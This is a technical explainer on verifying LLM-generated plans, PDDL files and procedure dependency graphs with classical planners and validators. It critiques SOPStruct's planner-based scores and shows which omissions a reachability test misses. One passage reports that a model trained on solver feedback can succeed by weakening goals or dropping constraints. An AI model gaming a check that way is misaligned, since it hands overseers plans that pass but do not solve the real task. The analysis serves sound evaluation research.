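# Checking LLM-Generated Plans with Classical Planners: What a Reachability Test Shows and What It Misses

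## What does a classical planner check?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planning program takes a description of a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In classical planning, the simplest version of the problem, the starting situation is fully known, every action has exactly one result, and only actions change the situation.

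Classical planners are now also used to check the output of large language models. A language model can read a task in ordinary prose and either write a plan for it or translate it into the formal notation that a planner reads. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, describe these as two separate lines of research, one using language models as planners and the other using them as "formalizers" that leave the search to a planner. Both kinds of output need checking, and a classical planner is an attractive tool for this because its answer follows from its input by fixed rules and nobody has to write down the right plan beforehand. How useful that answer is depends on where the input came from.

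### A planning task, worked by hand

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gives the standard definition of a planning task as a tuple Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩. S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, s₀ is the initial state, and G is the set of goal states. The partial function γ takes a state and an action and returns the next state. If the action's requirements do not hold in that state, γ is undefined and the action is not applicable. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if each action is applicable in the state produced by the earlier ones, and valid if it is executable and its final state is in G. The task is solvable if at least one valid plan exists.

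Instead of writing out γ state by state, planning researchers use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a competition committee published in 1998. According to the committee's manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the notation covers the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, and leaves out advice about which ones to pick. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which become true or false after it. Facts not mentioned in the effects stay the same. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file holds the actions, and the problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011), which extends the language to time and numbers, points out that this split lets one domain file serve many problems.

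The 1998 manual has a good small example. A person has a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. The briefcase and the dictionary should end up at the office, and the paycheck should stay at home. With the names spelled out, the core of the problem file looks like this:

```
(:init (at briefcase home) (at dictionary home)
       (at paycheck home) (in paycheck))
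(:goal (and (at briefcase office) (at dictionary office)
            (at paycheck home)))
```

The domain has three actions. "Take out" removes an item from the briefcase. "Put in" places an item in the briefcase, and has an effect only if the two are in the same place. "Move" has the precondition that the briefcase is at the point of departure, and its effects shift the briefcase along with everything inside it. Three steps are enough:

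| Step | Briefcase | Dictionary | Paycheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | home | home, loose | home, in briefcase |
| Take out paycheck | home | home, loose | home, loose |
| Put in dictionary | home | home, in briefcase | home, loose |
| Move briefcase to office | office | office, in briefcase | home, loose |

The last row satisfies all three goal facts, so the plan is valid. Swapping the first two steps gives another valid plan. Leaving out the first step gives a plan that is executable but not valid, because the paycheck ends up at the office along with the dictionary. A plan that begins by moving the briefcase from the office to home is not executable, because the briefcase is not at the office.

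The briefcase can be in two places, and each of the other two items can be in the briefcase, loose at home or loose at the office, so the task has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 states. All of them are reachable from the start, and the goal holds in two of them.

### Replaying a plan and searching for one

Working through the table by hand is plan validation, which means checking a given sequence of actions by replaying it. The usual program for this is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). It takes a domain file, a problem file and a plan, and reports whether the plan is valid. If the plan has a flaw, VAL also describes the flaw and advises how to repair it. Given the shortened briefcase plan, a validator would find that every precondition is satisfied but one goal fact, the paycheck at home, is false at the end.

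VAL checks a plan the same way regardless of where it came from. Howey and his co-authors used it in a space operations project to check plans written by people. For plain tasks like this one, the check also takes little computation because it needs only a single pass through the steps. But VAL checks only the plan it is given, so rejecting the shortened plan doesn't show whether another plan would work.

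A solvability test checks whether any plan reaches the goal. Fast Downward, a planner widely used in this research, takes only the domain file and the problem file as input, not a plan. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes three stages. The translation stage regroups the many yes-or-no facts into fewer variables with several values each, such as "where the paycheck is". The compilation stage works out how each variable can change and which variables depend on which others. The search stage then moves forward from the initial state by trying applicable actions, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. In general, this search is much harder than replaying a given plan. Finding a plan is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that no known method is fast on every input, and Helmert notes that this is true even for tasks with a neat hierarchical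 structure.

If the search succeeds, it returns a plan, which shows that the task is solvable. If it fails, either no plan exists or the search was incomplete. For example, if someone deletes the "take out" action from the briefcase domain, the paycheck can never leave the briefcase. Only four states are then reachable, and none is a goal state, so a search that visits all four proves that no plan exists. A search that stops early, because it runs out of time or its settings make it skip some states, doesn't show whether a plan exists.

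Fast Downward's *Exit Codes* list 0 for success, 11 for a provably unsolvable task and 12 for a search that ended without finding a solution, with further codes for exhausted time or memory and for malformed input. In *Analyse whether a configuration guarantees completeness*, a thread that gabi (2026) opened on the planner's issue tracker, the developers objected that the planner printed that it had completely explored the state space even under settings that do not guarantee this. Their revision analyses the settings first, uses code 11 in more cases, and adds a code 13 for "no solution within the given cost limit". In July, simon (2026) observed in *report unsolvability for bounded search algos if the bound was not used* that a search with a limit still reported a weaker result than necessary when the limit had never come into play.

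Researchers often run a planner and then a plan validator. Rosa and colleagues, for example, run Fast Downward on a generated problem and pass the resulting plan to VAL. This is a sensible guard against bugs in the planner, but it adds almost no evidence about whether the problem file describes the right problem, because both programs read the same file.

### Whose rules does the check use?

A language model may output a plan, a dependency graph or a PDDL model. VAL can directly check a plan against a domain and problem file, if these are available, and a PDDL model can be given to Fast Downward without conversion.

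A dependency graph has no initial state or goal in the planner's sense, so someone must convert it into a planning task before a planner can check it. Garg, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Structured Plan Representation of Procedures with LLMs*, define a dependency graph as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of steps in a procedure and an edge from vᵢ to vⱼ means that vⱼ depends on vᵢ. Step vⱼ may need something vᵢ produces, or it may only have to come later. Their system, SOPStruct, converts dependency graphs of written business procedures and recipes into planning tasks.

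Who wrote the rules matters more than their format. A trusted model is a set of rules that someone wrote or verified independently of the language model under test, while a generated model is one that the language model wrote itself. The same program gives a very different kind of evidence depending on which of the two it uses.

Suppose a language model translates the briefcase story into PDDL but omits the fact that the paycheck is in the briefcase. Fast Downward finds a two-step plan, which is to put in the dictionary and move the briefcase. VAL confirms that the plan is valid. Both programs have worked correctly, but a person who follows the plan arrives at the office with the paycheck. Replaying the two steps against the original problem file reveals the mistake. If the model instead omits the "take out" action, the planner correctly finds the generated task unsolvable, although the real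 task can be solved in three steps.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues test language models on 50 tasks in five domains, including ten unsolvable tasks. They check each plan against a trusted PDDL model that the language model never sees. GPT-5 wrote the prose task descriptions from the PDDL files, and the researchers compared the two by hand. When a plan fails, they can therefore attribute the failure to the plan with some confidence. They can also distinguish a plan that violates a precondition from one that runs to the end but misses the goal. Across four language models, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a complete plan, and no configuration solved more than 40% when it had to act step by step. The systems recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of episodes. These results can measure planning ability only because the tested systems did not write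 the rules.

Rosa and colleagues' pipeline supplies the domain file, and the language model writes only the problem file. The actions are therefore defined correctly, and a separate check catches undeclared objects and misused predicates. But the language model still writes the initial state and the goal, which is where the paycheck was left out in the example above.

At the far end, the language model writes both the domain and the problem file. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, with Fast Downward as the only outside source of feedback. They note that the planner solves the task as the model specified it, so the model can succeed by weakening the goal or dropping a constraint, which makes the task easier. A dependency graph that a language model extracts from a procedure also belongs at this end. A human may have written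 the general rule that a step can run once its inputs are available, but the model's output determines which steps exist and which inputs they need.

Mistakes in generated models are common enough for this to matter. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from prose into PDDL had the right meaning. The rate may differ for other domains or newer models, but this result makes it hard to assume that a generated model is correct.

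### What "sound" means

Much of the confusion about these checks comes from the word "sound", which has several meanings in the same few papers.

Logicians and planning researchers apply the word "sound" to procedures. An inference procedure is sound if it draws only conclusions that follow from its premises, and a planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid for the task it received. A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Howey and his co-authors remark that a proof of soundness depends on how whoever wrote it formulated the meaning of the notation, which is one reason they wanted a common validator for planners already proven sound.

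A single plan is valid or invalid for a particular task. People also call a valid plan "sound", which does little harm as long as everyone remembers which task is meant.

Garg and colleagues apply the word to a graph. If the planner finds a plan, they write, the graph "is guaranteed to be sound". The guarantee is real but narrow, and "structural soundness" is a safer name for it: the declared steps can be put in an order such that every declared input is available when a step needs it. (Research on business processes has a stricter notion for what it calls workflow nets, one that concerns every possible run of a process.)

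In everyday use, a sound procedure is one that is correct and worth following. None of the technical senses of "sound" implies this. A sound planner can return a valid plan for a structurally sound graph of a laboratory protocol even if the graph lacks the step for switching off the gas. If the language model never wrote that step down, no declared input depends on it, so the planner cannot detect the omission.

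### Ground truth and references

Calling the graph of the protocol wrong requires something to compare it with. Ground truth is the facts that determine whether an output is correct, whether or not anyone has recorded them. A reference is a recorded answer that stands in for those facts, such as a PDDL file written by an expert or a list of the actions a competent person took. Researchers often have no reference, but that does not mean there is no ground truth.

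In the briefcase task, if the reference is the plan in the table, a program that compares plans line by line will reject the version with the first two steps swapped, even though it is just as good. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) instead defines a set of faithful executions for each task. These may differ in the order of independent steps or in how finely they divide a sub-goal, and an execution succeeds if it matches any of them.

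Garg and colleagues observe that people can structure the same written procedure in several valid ways, so defining a single ground truth, which this report calls a reference, is often infeasible. The procedure still rules out some graphs. For example, if it requires a manager to approve a payment before the bank transfer, every graph without that approval is wrong.

The same problem arises when the output is a PDDL file. Suppose a translation of the briefcase story adds to the goal that the paycheck is not in the briefcase. The addition is redundant, since a paycheck at home cannot be inside a briefcase at the office, but a comparison of goal facts would count it as a mismatch. Rosa and colleagues therefore compare each file with their reference file in two ways. The structural comparison allows for renamed objects but otherwise requires the same objects, initial facts, goal facts and quantity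 to optimise. The other comparison fills in the unstated parts of the goal and then checks whether the two problems are equivalent in meaning. It is available only for domains where someone has programmed the necessary knowledge, such as the stacking puzzle Blocksworld.

References can also contain plain errors. Fox and Long illustrate PDDL with a truck that has to get from Rome to Paris on half a tank, enough for one trip. In the printed problem file, "accessible" is misspelled in the line that makes Paris accessible to the truck from Rome. A strict parser would reject the file for using an undeclared predicate. A planner that accepted the misspelling would find no plan, because the truck could only drive to Berlin.

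## How is a written procedure turned into a planning problem?

SOPStruct, which Garg and colleagues built at JP Morgan AI Research, turns a written text into a planning task. The language model GPT-4 converts a standard operating procedure, an organisation's written instructions for a recurring job, into a graph. A classical planner and GPT-4 together then give the graph six scores.

### From text to graph

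SOPStruct first splits the procedure into segments. GPT-4 marks where each part of the process ends, and an ordinary program cuts the text at those marks, so the segments keep the original wording. If a segment is still too long, the same method can split it again. Garg and colleagues argue that a model converting a long procedure in one go keeps the broad outline but loses details, even if the whole document fits within the model's input limit. Their argument is plausible but untested, because none of their experiments runs SOPStruct without segmentation.

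Next, GPT-4 breaks each segment into subtasks, and each subtask becomes a node of the graph. For every node the model fills in the same form:

| Field | What GPT-4 enters |
|---|---|
| Name | A label for the subtask |
| Description | What to do, in detail |
| Dependencies | The other subtasks that this one depends on |
| Inputs | Things the subtask needs that are there from the start |
| Inputs from dependencies | Things the subtask needs from earlier subtasks, each matched to its source |
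| Output | The things the subtask produces |
| Category | Human input, information processing, information extraction, knowledge or decision |

The two input fields matter most for the planner. For each thing a step needs, GPT-4 decides whether it is available from the start or an earlier step has to produce it. The categories suit office work better than cooking, since baking would probably have to go under "information processing", but the planning encoding doesn't use them.

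The pieces from the different segments must then be combined into one graph. Garg and colleagues show this step only as a box labelled "Aggregation" in a diagram. They describe it more fully in *PADME* (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later system that executes procedures. That system gives the model the graph built so far at the start of each new segment, so that a late step can refer to an early result, and merges the pieces at the end.

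The merged graph has to be acyclic, so no chain of dependencies can lead from a step back to itself. This guarantees at least one order of the steps that respects every dependency. Steps that don't depend on each other can also run in parallel. In one of the paper's examples, a bicycle maker that has accepted an order can procure parts and start assembly at the same time, if its stock allows.

### The planning encoding

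Garg and colleagues use one PDDL domain for all graphs, and a program generates a new problem file for each graph. The objects are subtasks and variables, where "variable" means anything that a subtask needs or produces, be it a customer's address or a can of corn. The domain has these predicates, which are the kinds of fact that a state can contain:

- `available ?v`: the variable v is ready for use.
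- `required-input ?v ?s`: subtask s needs v before it can run.
- `subtask-output ?v ?s`: running s makes v available.
- `map ?v1 ?v2`: the name v1 can stand for the name v2.

The paper also lists a version of `required-input` that takes a variable but no subtask, which the actions don't seem to need. Only `available` facts change during the search, since the others describe the graph.

There are two actions. "Execute-subtask" runs a subtask if all its required inputs are available, and makes its outputs available. "Assign" carries availability over from one name to another if a `map` fact links the two. Garg and colleagues describe both in words and print no code, but a direct translation into PDDL looks like this:

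```
(:action execute-subtask
  :parameters (?s - subtask)
  :precondition (forall (?v - variable)
     (imply (required-input ?v ?s) (available ?v)))
  :effect (forall (?v - variable)
     (when (subtask-output ?v ?s) (available ?v))))

(:action assign
  :parameters (?v1 - variable ?v2 - variable)
  :precondition (and (map ?v1 ?v2) (available ?v1))
  :effect (available ?v2))
```

The precondition of the first action goes through every variable and checks that those the subtask requires are available. The effect goes through them again and makes the subtask's outputs available. The second action is slightly simpler than the paper's wording, in which "assign" copies the truth value of v1. Taken literally, that would also let the planner make v2 unavailable by copying from an unavailable v1. Leaving this option out doesn't change which graphs have a plan, because no precondition or goal requires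 a variable to be unavailable.

The same technique, a generic action with the real content stored as facts, can express more than procedures. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (Haslum and Corrêa, 2024) shows that a domain with a single action called `apply` can express any classical planning problem, provided that someone first lists all the problem's concrete facts and actions. The problem files record what each action needs, what it makes true and what it makes false. SOPStruct's `required-input` and `subtask-output` correspond to the first two. It has no counterpart to the third, so nothing that becomes available is ever used up, which is one reason its goals are easy to reach.

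The `forall` and `when` constructions belong to ADL, a group of PDDL features that *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* describes as covering quantifiers and conditional effects. Anyone rebuilding the check needs a planner that supports them. Garg and colleagues do not name the planner they used, but Fast Downward would be a natural choice, since Helmert includes ADL conditions and effects among the features it handles. Haslum and Corrêa also print a version of their domain that avoids these features by checking an action's preconditions one after another.

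The problem file comes directly from the node fields. Everything listed under "inputs" in any node is available in the initial state. The required inputs and outputs of each subtask become fixed facts, as do the matches between names. The goal is for the outputs of all subtasks to be available.

### A corn casserole in PDDL

Garg and colleagues illustrate their system with a recipe for corn casserole. The cook mixes two cans of corn with crackers, an egg, pepper and two teaspoons of melted butter, puts the mixture into a buttered dish, dots it with the other four teaspoons of butter, and bakes it for an hour at 350°F. One node per sentence gives a graph of four steps:

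| Step | Dependencies | Inputs | Inputs from dependencies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mix | none | corn, crackers, egg, melted butter, pepper | none | mixture |
| place | mix | buttered dish | filling (the "mixture" from mix) | filled dish |
| dot | place | remaining butter | filled dish | dotted dish |
| bake | dot | none | dotted dish | casserole |

The second row has "filling" where the first has "mixture", to show what the name matching is for. A language model that writes its nodes one after another can easily end up with two names for the same thing. The core of the problem file is then:

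```
(:objects
  mix place dot bake - subtask
  corn crackers egg melted-butter pepper
  buttered-dish remaining-butter mixture filling
  filled-dish dotted-dish casserole - variable)

(:init
  (available corn) (available crackers) (available egg)
  (available melted-butter) (available pepper)
  (available buttered-dish) (available remaining-butter)

  (required-input corn mix) (required-input crackers mix)
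  (required-input egg mix) (required-input pepper mix)
  (required-input melted-butter mix)
  (required-input buttered-dish place)
  (required-input filling place)
  (required-input remaining-butter dot)
  (required-input filled-dish dot)
  (required-input dotted-dish bake)

  (subtask-output mixture mix)
  (subtask-output filled-dish place)
  (subtask-output dotted-dish dot)
  (subtask-output casserole bake)

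  (map mixture filling))

(:goal (and (available mixture) (available filled-dish)
            (available dotted-dish) (available casserole)))
```

At the start only "mix" can run, because every other step needs something that isn't available yet. Running "mix" makes the mixture available, "assign" then makes the filling available, and "place", "dot" and "bake" follow in turn. The plan has five actions, and no shorter one reaches the goal. The check is good at catching omissions such as a missing match between two names. If GPT-4 had not matched "mixture" with "filling", the `map` fact would be missing, "place" could never run, and the planner would find no plan.

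The paper isn't consistent about the goal. The encoding uses the outputs of all subtasks, with "additional checks" against the specified goals that the paper doesn't explain. In the definition of the scores, the goal includes only outputs that no later subtask uses, which here means the casserole. In the background section, the goal is to reach "one of" the leaf nodes, the steps that no other step depends on. All three versions lead to the same plan for the casserole. But if the recipe had a second branch for a sauce that needed an ingredient no node supplies, the task would be unsolvable under the first two versions, while under the third the planner could reach the goal by baking the casserole alone.

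SOPStruct's own graph of this recipe is different again. Garg and colleagues print the first and last of its six subtasks, and the first is to gather the ingredients, which the recipe doesn't mention. They don't count this as an error, and it hardly is one. But when GPT-4, asked for a plan without a prescribed format, adds instructions to preheat the oven and let the dish cool, they count that as a hallucination. Many cooks would see preheating as implied by "bake at 350°F", so telling a helpful addition from an invention takes some judgement. The planner can't help with this, because an invented step with properly declared inputs and outputs runs like any other.

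### Three scores by rule and three by GPT-4

Garg and colleagues call three of their scores deterministic, which means that the same graph always gets the same result.

The structured plan score depends on whether the planner finds a plan. The dependency score checks for subtasks that expect data from another subtask without listing it as a dependency. If "place" took its filling from "mix" but had an empty dependency field, it would fail this check. The planner would still find the five-action plan, at least with the predicates listed above, because none of them represents the dependency field. The third score, "input from dependency", tests whether an earlier subtask outputs what a later one expects from it. If "place" expected dough from "mix", it would fail. The paper assigns all three scores to the planner, but the second and third can be computed by comparing fields, without a search.

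All three scores compare the graph only with itself. For the other three, GPT-4 compares the graph with the text of the procedure. For the initial state score, it compares everything in the graph's "inputs" fields with the starting materials or information in the procedure, allowing for differences in wording. For the goal state score, it compares the unused outputs with what the procedure should produce. For the completeness score, it looks for relevant information in the procedure that the graph has left out. If the "mix" node were missing the egg, these three scores would show it, since the four steps would still run without one.

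### Results on three datasets

The experiments cover three datasets, which Garg and colleagues rank from simple to complex.

The simplest is *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a test of how well language models can chain calls to software functions. It contains over 1,800 requests in which the result of one call feeds into a later one. In one of them, the task is to find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster with sides of 3.4 feet. The solution takes four calls: compute the area of the square, divide it by 2, divide the result by pi, and take the square root, which gives 1.3564 feet. Each call has a label, which later calls use to refer to its result. About three quarters of the requests are maths problems like this, with 5.1 calls on average. The rest come from programming and average 2.1 calls.

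The second dataset is RecipeNLG, a collection of cooking recipes. The third is a set of business process descriptions from *NL2ProcessOps* (Monti, Leotta and colleagues, 2024), which uses language models to turn such descriptions into executable code.

SOPStruct scored 100% on all three deterministic scores for all three datasets. The scores from GPT-4 were a little lower, at 95.7% to 96.7% for the initial state, 93.3% to 97.8% for the goal state, and 92.5% to 95.7% for completeness.

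Garg and colleagues compare these results with three other ways of getting a plan out of GPT-4. Zero-shot generation is a plain request without a prescribed format or examples. Code-style generation produces something like a short computer program. The third method, also from Monti and colleagues, produces a diagram in BPMN, a standard flowchart notation for business processes. The table gives the structured plan score first and the completeness score second, in per cent:

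| Method | API calls | Recipes | Business processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 66 / 50 | 73.4 / 59.1 | 80.8 / 71.7 |
| Code-style | 89.7 / 72.8 | 90.4 / 89.2 | 66.2 / 55.7 |
| BPMN | 84 / 78.5 | 76.4 / 78.2 | 62.2 / 52.3 |
| SOPStruct | 100 / 95.7 | 100 / 92.5 | 100 / 94 |

### What the comparison can support

The first number in each cell of the results tables doesn't measure the same thing for every method, so SOPStruct's apparent large lead on it is not a like-for-like comparison. The other methods produce prose, code or diagrams without the input and output fields that the encoding needs, so Garg and colleagues could not run the planner on them and had GPT-4 score their structure instead. They say so in a note, but the tables put both kinds of score in the same row.

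The BPMN version of the casserole shows how much the two can differ. It is a simple chain: start, mix the corn, dot with butter, bake, end. Garg and colleagues rightly complain that the first step leaves out the crackers, egg, melted butter and pepper, and the step of filling the dish is also missing. But the chain is unbroken, so if someone wrote it out as nodes with matching inputs and outputs, the planner would find a path from start to end. GPT-4 may well have given plans like this a low structure score because of the missing content, which the planner can't detect. The paper doesn't report the reasons for GPT-4's scores, so we can't tell how much of the gap is really about structure.

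The comparison would have been fairer if GPT-4 had also scored the structure of SOPStruct's graphs, or if the other methods' plans had been converted to the same node format and run through the planner. The planner test might not have distinguished the methods, though, because the other plans might also have reached 100%.

When a system scores 100% on every dataset, the score can't show whether a new version is better, whether segmentation helps, or whether business processes are harder than recipes. It could still reveal a worse system.

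The completeness scores are a better basis for comparison, because GPT-4 assigned them for all four methods. SOPStruct scores highest on every dataset. It leads code-style plans by only about three points on recipes, but on business processes it leads the next best method, zero-shot generation, by 22 points. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure for reporting accidents, the code-style plan left out the volunteer fire brigade and the volunteer water rescue service, while SOPStruct kept them. On business processes, zero-shot generation beats both code-style and BPMN plans on structure and completeness, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general remark that code-style and BPMN prompts lead to more reliable plans.

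Even so, the completeness scores are ratings by the same language model that wrote the plans, and no human checked them. The paper also doesn't give the number of procedures per dataset. The value 95.65% appears four times among SOPStruct's results and is about 22 out of 23. The sample may therefore be small, although averages of graded ratings could produce the same figure.

### Why Garg and colleagues did without a reference

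Garg and colleagues chose this design because they wanted an evaluation that works when nobody has written down the right answer, which they say is common in practice, and because one procedure allows several valid graphs.

The casserole recipe can be turned into a graph in more than one way. It calls for melted butter but has no step for melting it. The four-step graph treats melted butter as a starting ingredient, but a graph with an extra melting step would be just as good, as would one that makes buttering the dish a separate step.

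A business process description can also be modeled in different ways. The dataset *Textual Process Descriptions and Corresponding BPMN Models* (2023) contains 24 process descriptions, each with 8 to 11 candidate BPMN models. A human expert could still score every model from 0 to 5.

The SOPStruct paper describes defining a single ground truth as "often infeasible", which implies that a reference is sometimes feasible. *PAGED* (Du, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for extracting graphs of procedures from documents, a task close to SOPStruct's. NESTFUL, one of the three datasets in the SOPStruct experiments, also came with references. Each of its requests has a recorded sequence of calls and a final answer, as *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) confirms for the released set of 1,861 requests.

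Checking the final answer avoids much of the difficulty with multiple valid structures. When Basu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, it reproduced the entire recorded sequence for 28% of the requests but reached the correct answer for 60%. A strict comparison of sequences would therefore have marked at least 32% of the requests as wrong even though the final answer was right. Some of those answers may have been lucky, but checking the final answer gives credit for valid alternatives and still catches a chain of calls that runs without errors but produces the wrong result. Garg and colleagues report only the six scores for their API graphs, with no check of the final answer.

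## What does the planner compute on a dependency graph?

SOPStruct gives the planner an unusually easy problem. No step uses anything up, and no plan needs "assign" to make anything unavailable, so in effect the set of available things only grows as a plan proceeds.

A step that can run now can therefore still run later, whatever happens in between, and the planner can't make a wrong choice. Helmert and Röger (2025) prove this in *D2. Delete Relaxation*, a chapter of their lecture notes, for every task in which actions only add facts and no condition is negated. In their terms, a state s′ dominates a state s if every fact true in s is also true in s′. Any sequence of actions that works from s then also works from s′, and running an action always leads to a state that dominates the one before it.

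So a plan exists exactly when repeatedly running every enabled action, until no new facts appear, makes all the goal facts available. If this procedure reaches the goal, the order in which it ran the actions is itself a plan. Conversely, suppose a plan exists. Its first action needs only starting facts, so the procedure runs it too. Each later action needs only starting facts and the results of earlier actions, all of which the procedure also has, so it runs every action in the plan and reaches the goal.

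The encoding contains a hidden negation. "If s requires v, then v is available" means that either s does not require v or v is available. This is harmless because `required-input` facts never change. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) does the same kind of computation with rules in the database language Datalog, and it likewise allows negated preconditions only on facts whose truth value never changes. Otherwise a new fact could disable a rule that worked before.

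### The closure algorithm

The set of facts that this procedure ends with is called the closure of the starting facts. An efficient version keeps a count of the missing inputs for each step:

```
missing[s] := number of required inputs of s, for each step s
queue      := all starting inputs, and the outputs of
              every step with missing[s] = 0
available  := empty set

while queue is not empty:
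    take a name v out of queue
    if v is not in available:
        add v to available
        for each match from v to another name w:
            put w in queue
        for each step s that requires v:
            missing[s] := missing[s] - 1
            if missing[s] = 0:
                put the outputs of s in queue

pass if every goal name is in available
```

The algorithm adds each name to the set only once, so it looks at each required input, output and match at most once. Its running time therefore grows linearly with the length of the problem file. *D3. Delete Relaxation* (Helmert and Röger, 2025) gives the same bound for a greedy algorithm that runs any applicable action that adds something new. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives a simpler version that repeatedly passes over all the actions until nothing changes. It takes time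 proportional to mn² for m actions and n facts, which is slower but still manageable for a written procedure.

In logic, the graph is a Horn formula, because each step is a set of rules of the form "these inputs imply this output". Vijay Garg notes in *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* that such a formula has a unique smallest solution, which a program can find in linear time. The algorithm therefore reaches the same result whatever order it takes names from the queue.

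Hoffmann (2011), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, writes the procedure in rounds, each of which runs everything enabled so far. On the four-step casserole graph, the rounds look like this:

| Round | Runs for the first time | Becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | corn, crackers, egg, melted butter, pepper, buttered dish, remaining butter |
| 1 | mix | mixture |
| 2 | assign | filling |
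| 3 | place | filled dish |
| 4 | dot | dotted dish |
| 5 | bake | casserole |

All twelve names are available after round 5, so the graph passes. Without the match between "mixture" and "filling", the algorithm stops after round 1 with eight names, and the count for "place" shows one input still missing.

A failure is also easy to verify on a dependency graph, though not in planning generally. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert point out in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning* that a plan is simple to check, but a planner's finding that no plan exists has to be taken on trust. They propose certificates that an independent program can check, and for a dependency graph the closure is already such a certificate. Anyone can confirm that the eight names include all the starting ingredients, that no step or match leads from them to a ninth, and that the casserole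 is not among them.

### A path is not enough

Garg and colleagues describe their structured plan score as a test of whether the graph is connected, which requires only that some path of edges lead from the initial node to the final node. We can call this path reachability. The planner tests a stricter condition, prerequisite reachability, which requires every step on the way to have all its inputs.

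Path reachability suits graphs whose edges show where a process may go next. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the workflow graphs of AI agents. It uses breadth-first search to find every node that can be reached from the entry by following directed edges, in time linear in the number of nodes and edges. After the entry, a step needs only one incoming edge from a reachable step to be reachable itself, which is the right rule when branches are mutually exclusive.

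Even for such workflows, one successful route is weak evidence. Xavier and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts emails into urgent and normal, where a developer forgets to connect the drafting step for normal emails to the sending step. The exit is still reachable through the urgent branch, but normal emails get stuck. They therefore also look for dead ends and search backwards from the exits to find nodes that can't reach any exit.

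In a dependency graph, an edge means that one step needs another, so a step has to wait for all its incoming edges. Consider a small procedure for paying an invoice:

| Step | Inputs | Inputs from dependencies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| register | invoice | none | entry |
| approve | none | entry (from register) | signed form |
| pay | bank details | entry (from register), approval (from approve) | receipt |

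Two routes lead from "register" to "pay", one direct and one through "approve", so a path search succeeds. The closure starts with the invoice and the bank details, adds the entry and the signed form, and then stops, because "pay" needs something called "approval" and the signed form is not matched to that name.

The two tests give the same answer if every step has exactly one precondition. Bylander cites a result by Erol and colleagues for this case, in which each action has one positive precondition and only positive effects. Deciding whether a plan exists is then NLOGSPACE-complete, like finding a path in a directed graph.

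### What can fail when the graph supplies its own starting facts

Everything a node lists under "inputs" is available from the start, so a step can get stuck only on something another step is supposed to produce.

Suppose the algorithm has stopped without running "pay". Then at least one input to "pay" is missing. Either no step outputs that input under a matching name, or a step that outputs it has not run because it is missing an input too. Since the graph is finite, tracing the missing inputs backwards must end at a name that matches no output or return to a step already visited. The only possible causes of failure are therefore an unmatched name and a circular dependency.

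Unmatched names also occur in current agent workflows. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to check such workflows and includes an example in which a step called `compose_answer` reads fields such as `passages` and `summary` from an evidence pack. The preceding step produces a different structure that lacks these fields, so the check fails.

The planner cannot detect an input that GPT-4 has put in the wrong field. For example, if GPT-4 lists "approval" under the ordinary inputs of "pay", the approval is available from the start, and the graph passes even though the payment no longer depends on anyone approving it.

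The planner can also miss a circular dependency, for example when the goal includes only outputs that no other step uses. Two steps that feed only each other contribute nothing to that goal, so the planner never has to run them and the graph passes. The graph fails if the goal includes the outputs of all steps.

Reused names can hide a cycle under either definition. In the following graph, "revise" turns an old report and some comments into a new report, and "review" produces comments on the new report:

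| Step | Inputs | Inputs from dependencies | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| revise | report | comments (from review) | report |
| review | none | report (from revise) | comments |

The steps "review" and "revise" depend on each other, so neither can go first. But the problem file uses one object, "report", for both the old and new versions, and it is available from the start because "revise" lists it as an ordinary input. The planner runs "review" on the old report and then "revise", so the graph passes. The graph would also get full marks on SOPStruct's dependency score and "input from dependency" score, because its fields are consistent with each other. If the old and new reports had separate names, the planner would find no plan.

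The published encoding has no predicate for dependencies that set an order but don't involve data. If "draw blood" depends on "obtain consent" without using the consent form as an input, the planner can schedule the blood draw first. Two steps that each have to come before the other would also pass the reachability test.

A small change to the encoding would fix both problems. Each step gets an extra output, such as "consent done", and every step that depends on that step requires this output as an input. The planner then has to follow all declared edges, and the steps in any cycle, including the one between "revise" and "review", can never run.

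### Why planning is harder in general

In most planning domains, actions also have negative effects, called deletes, which remove facts. Bylander proved that with deletes, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has at most two positive preconditions and two effects. His proof turns a computation with limited memory into a planning task. Facts record the memory's contents, and actions carry out the computation by deleting old values and adding new ones. A general method for finding plans can therefore solve any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long that takes, once the problem is translated into a planning task.

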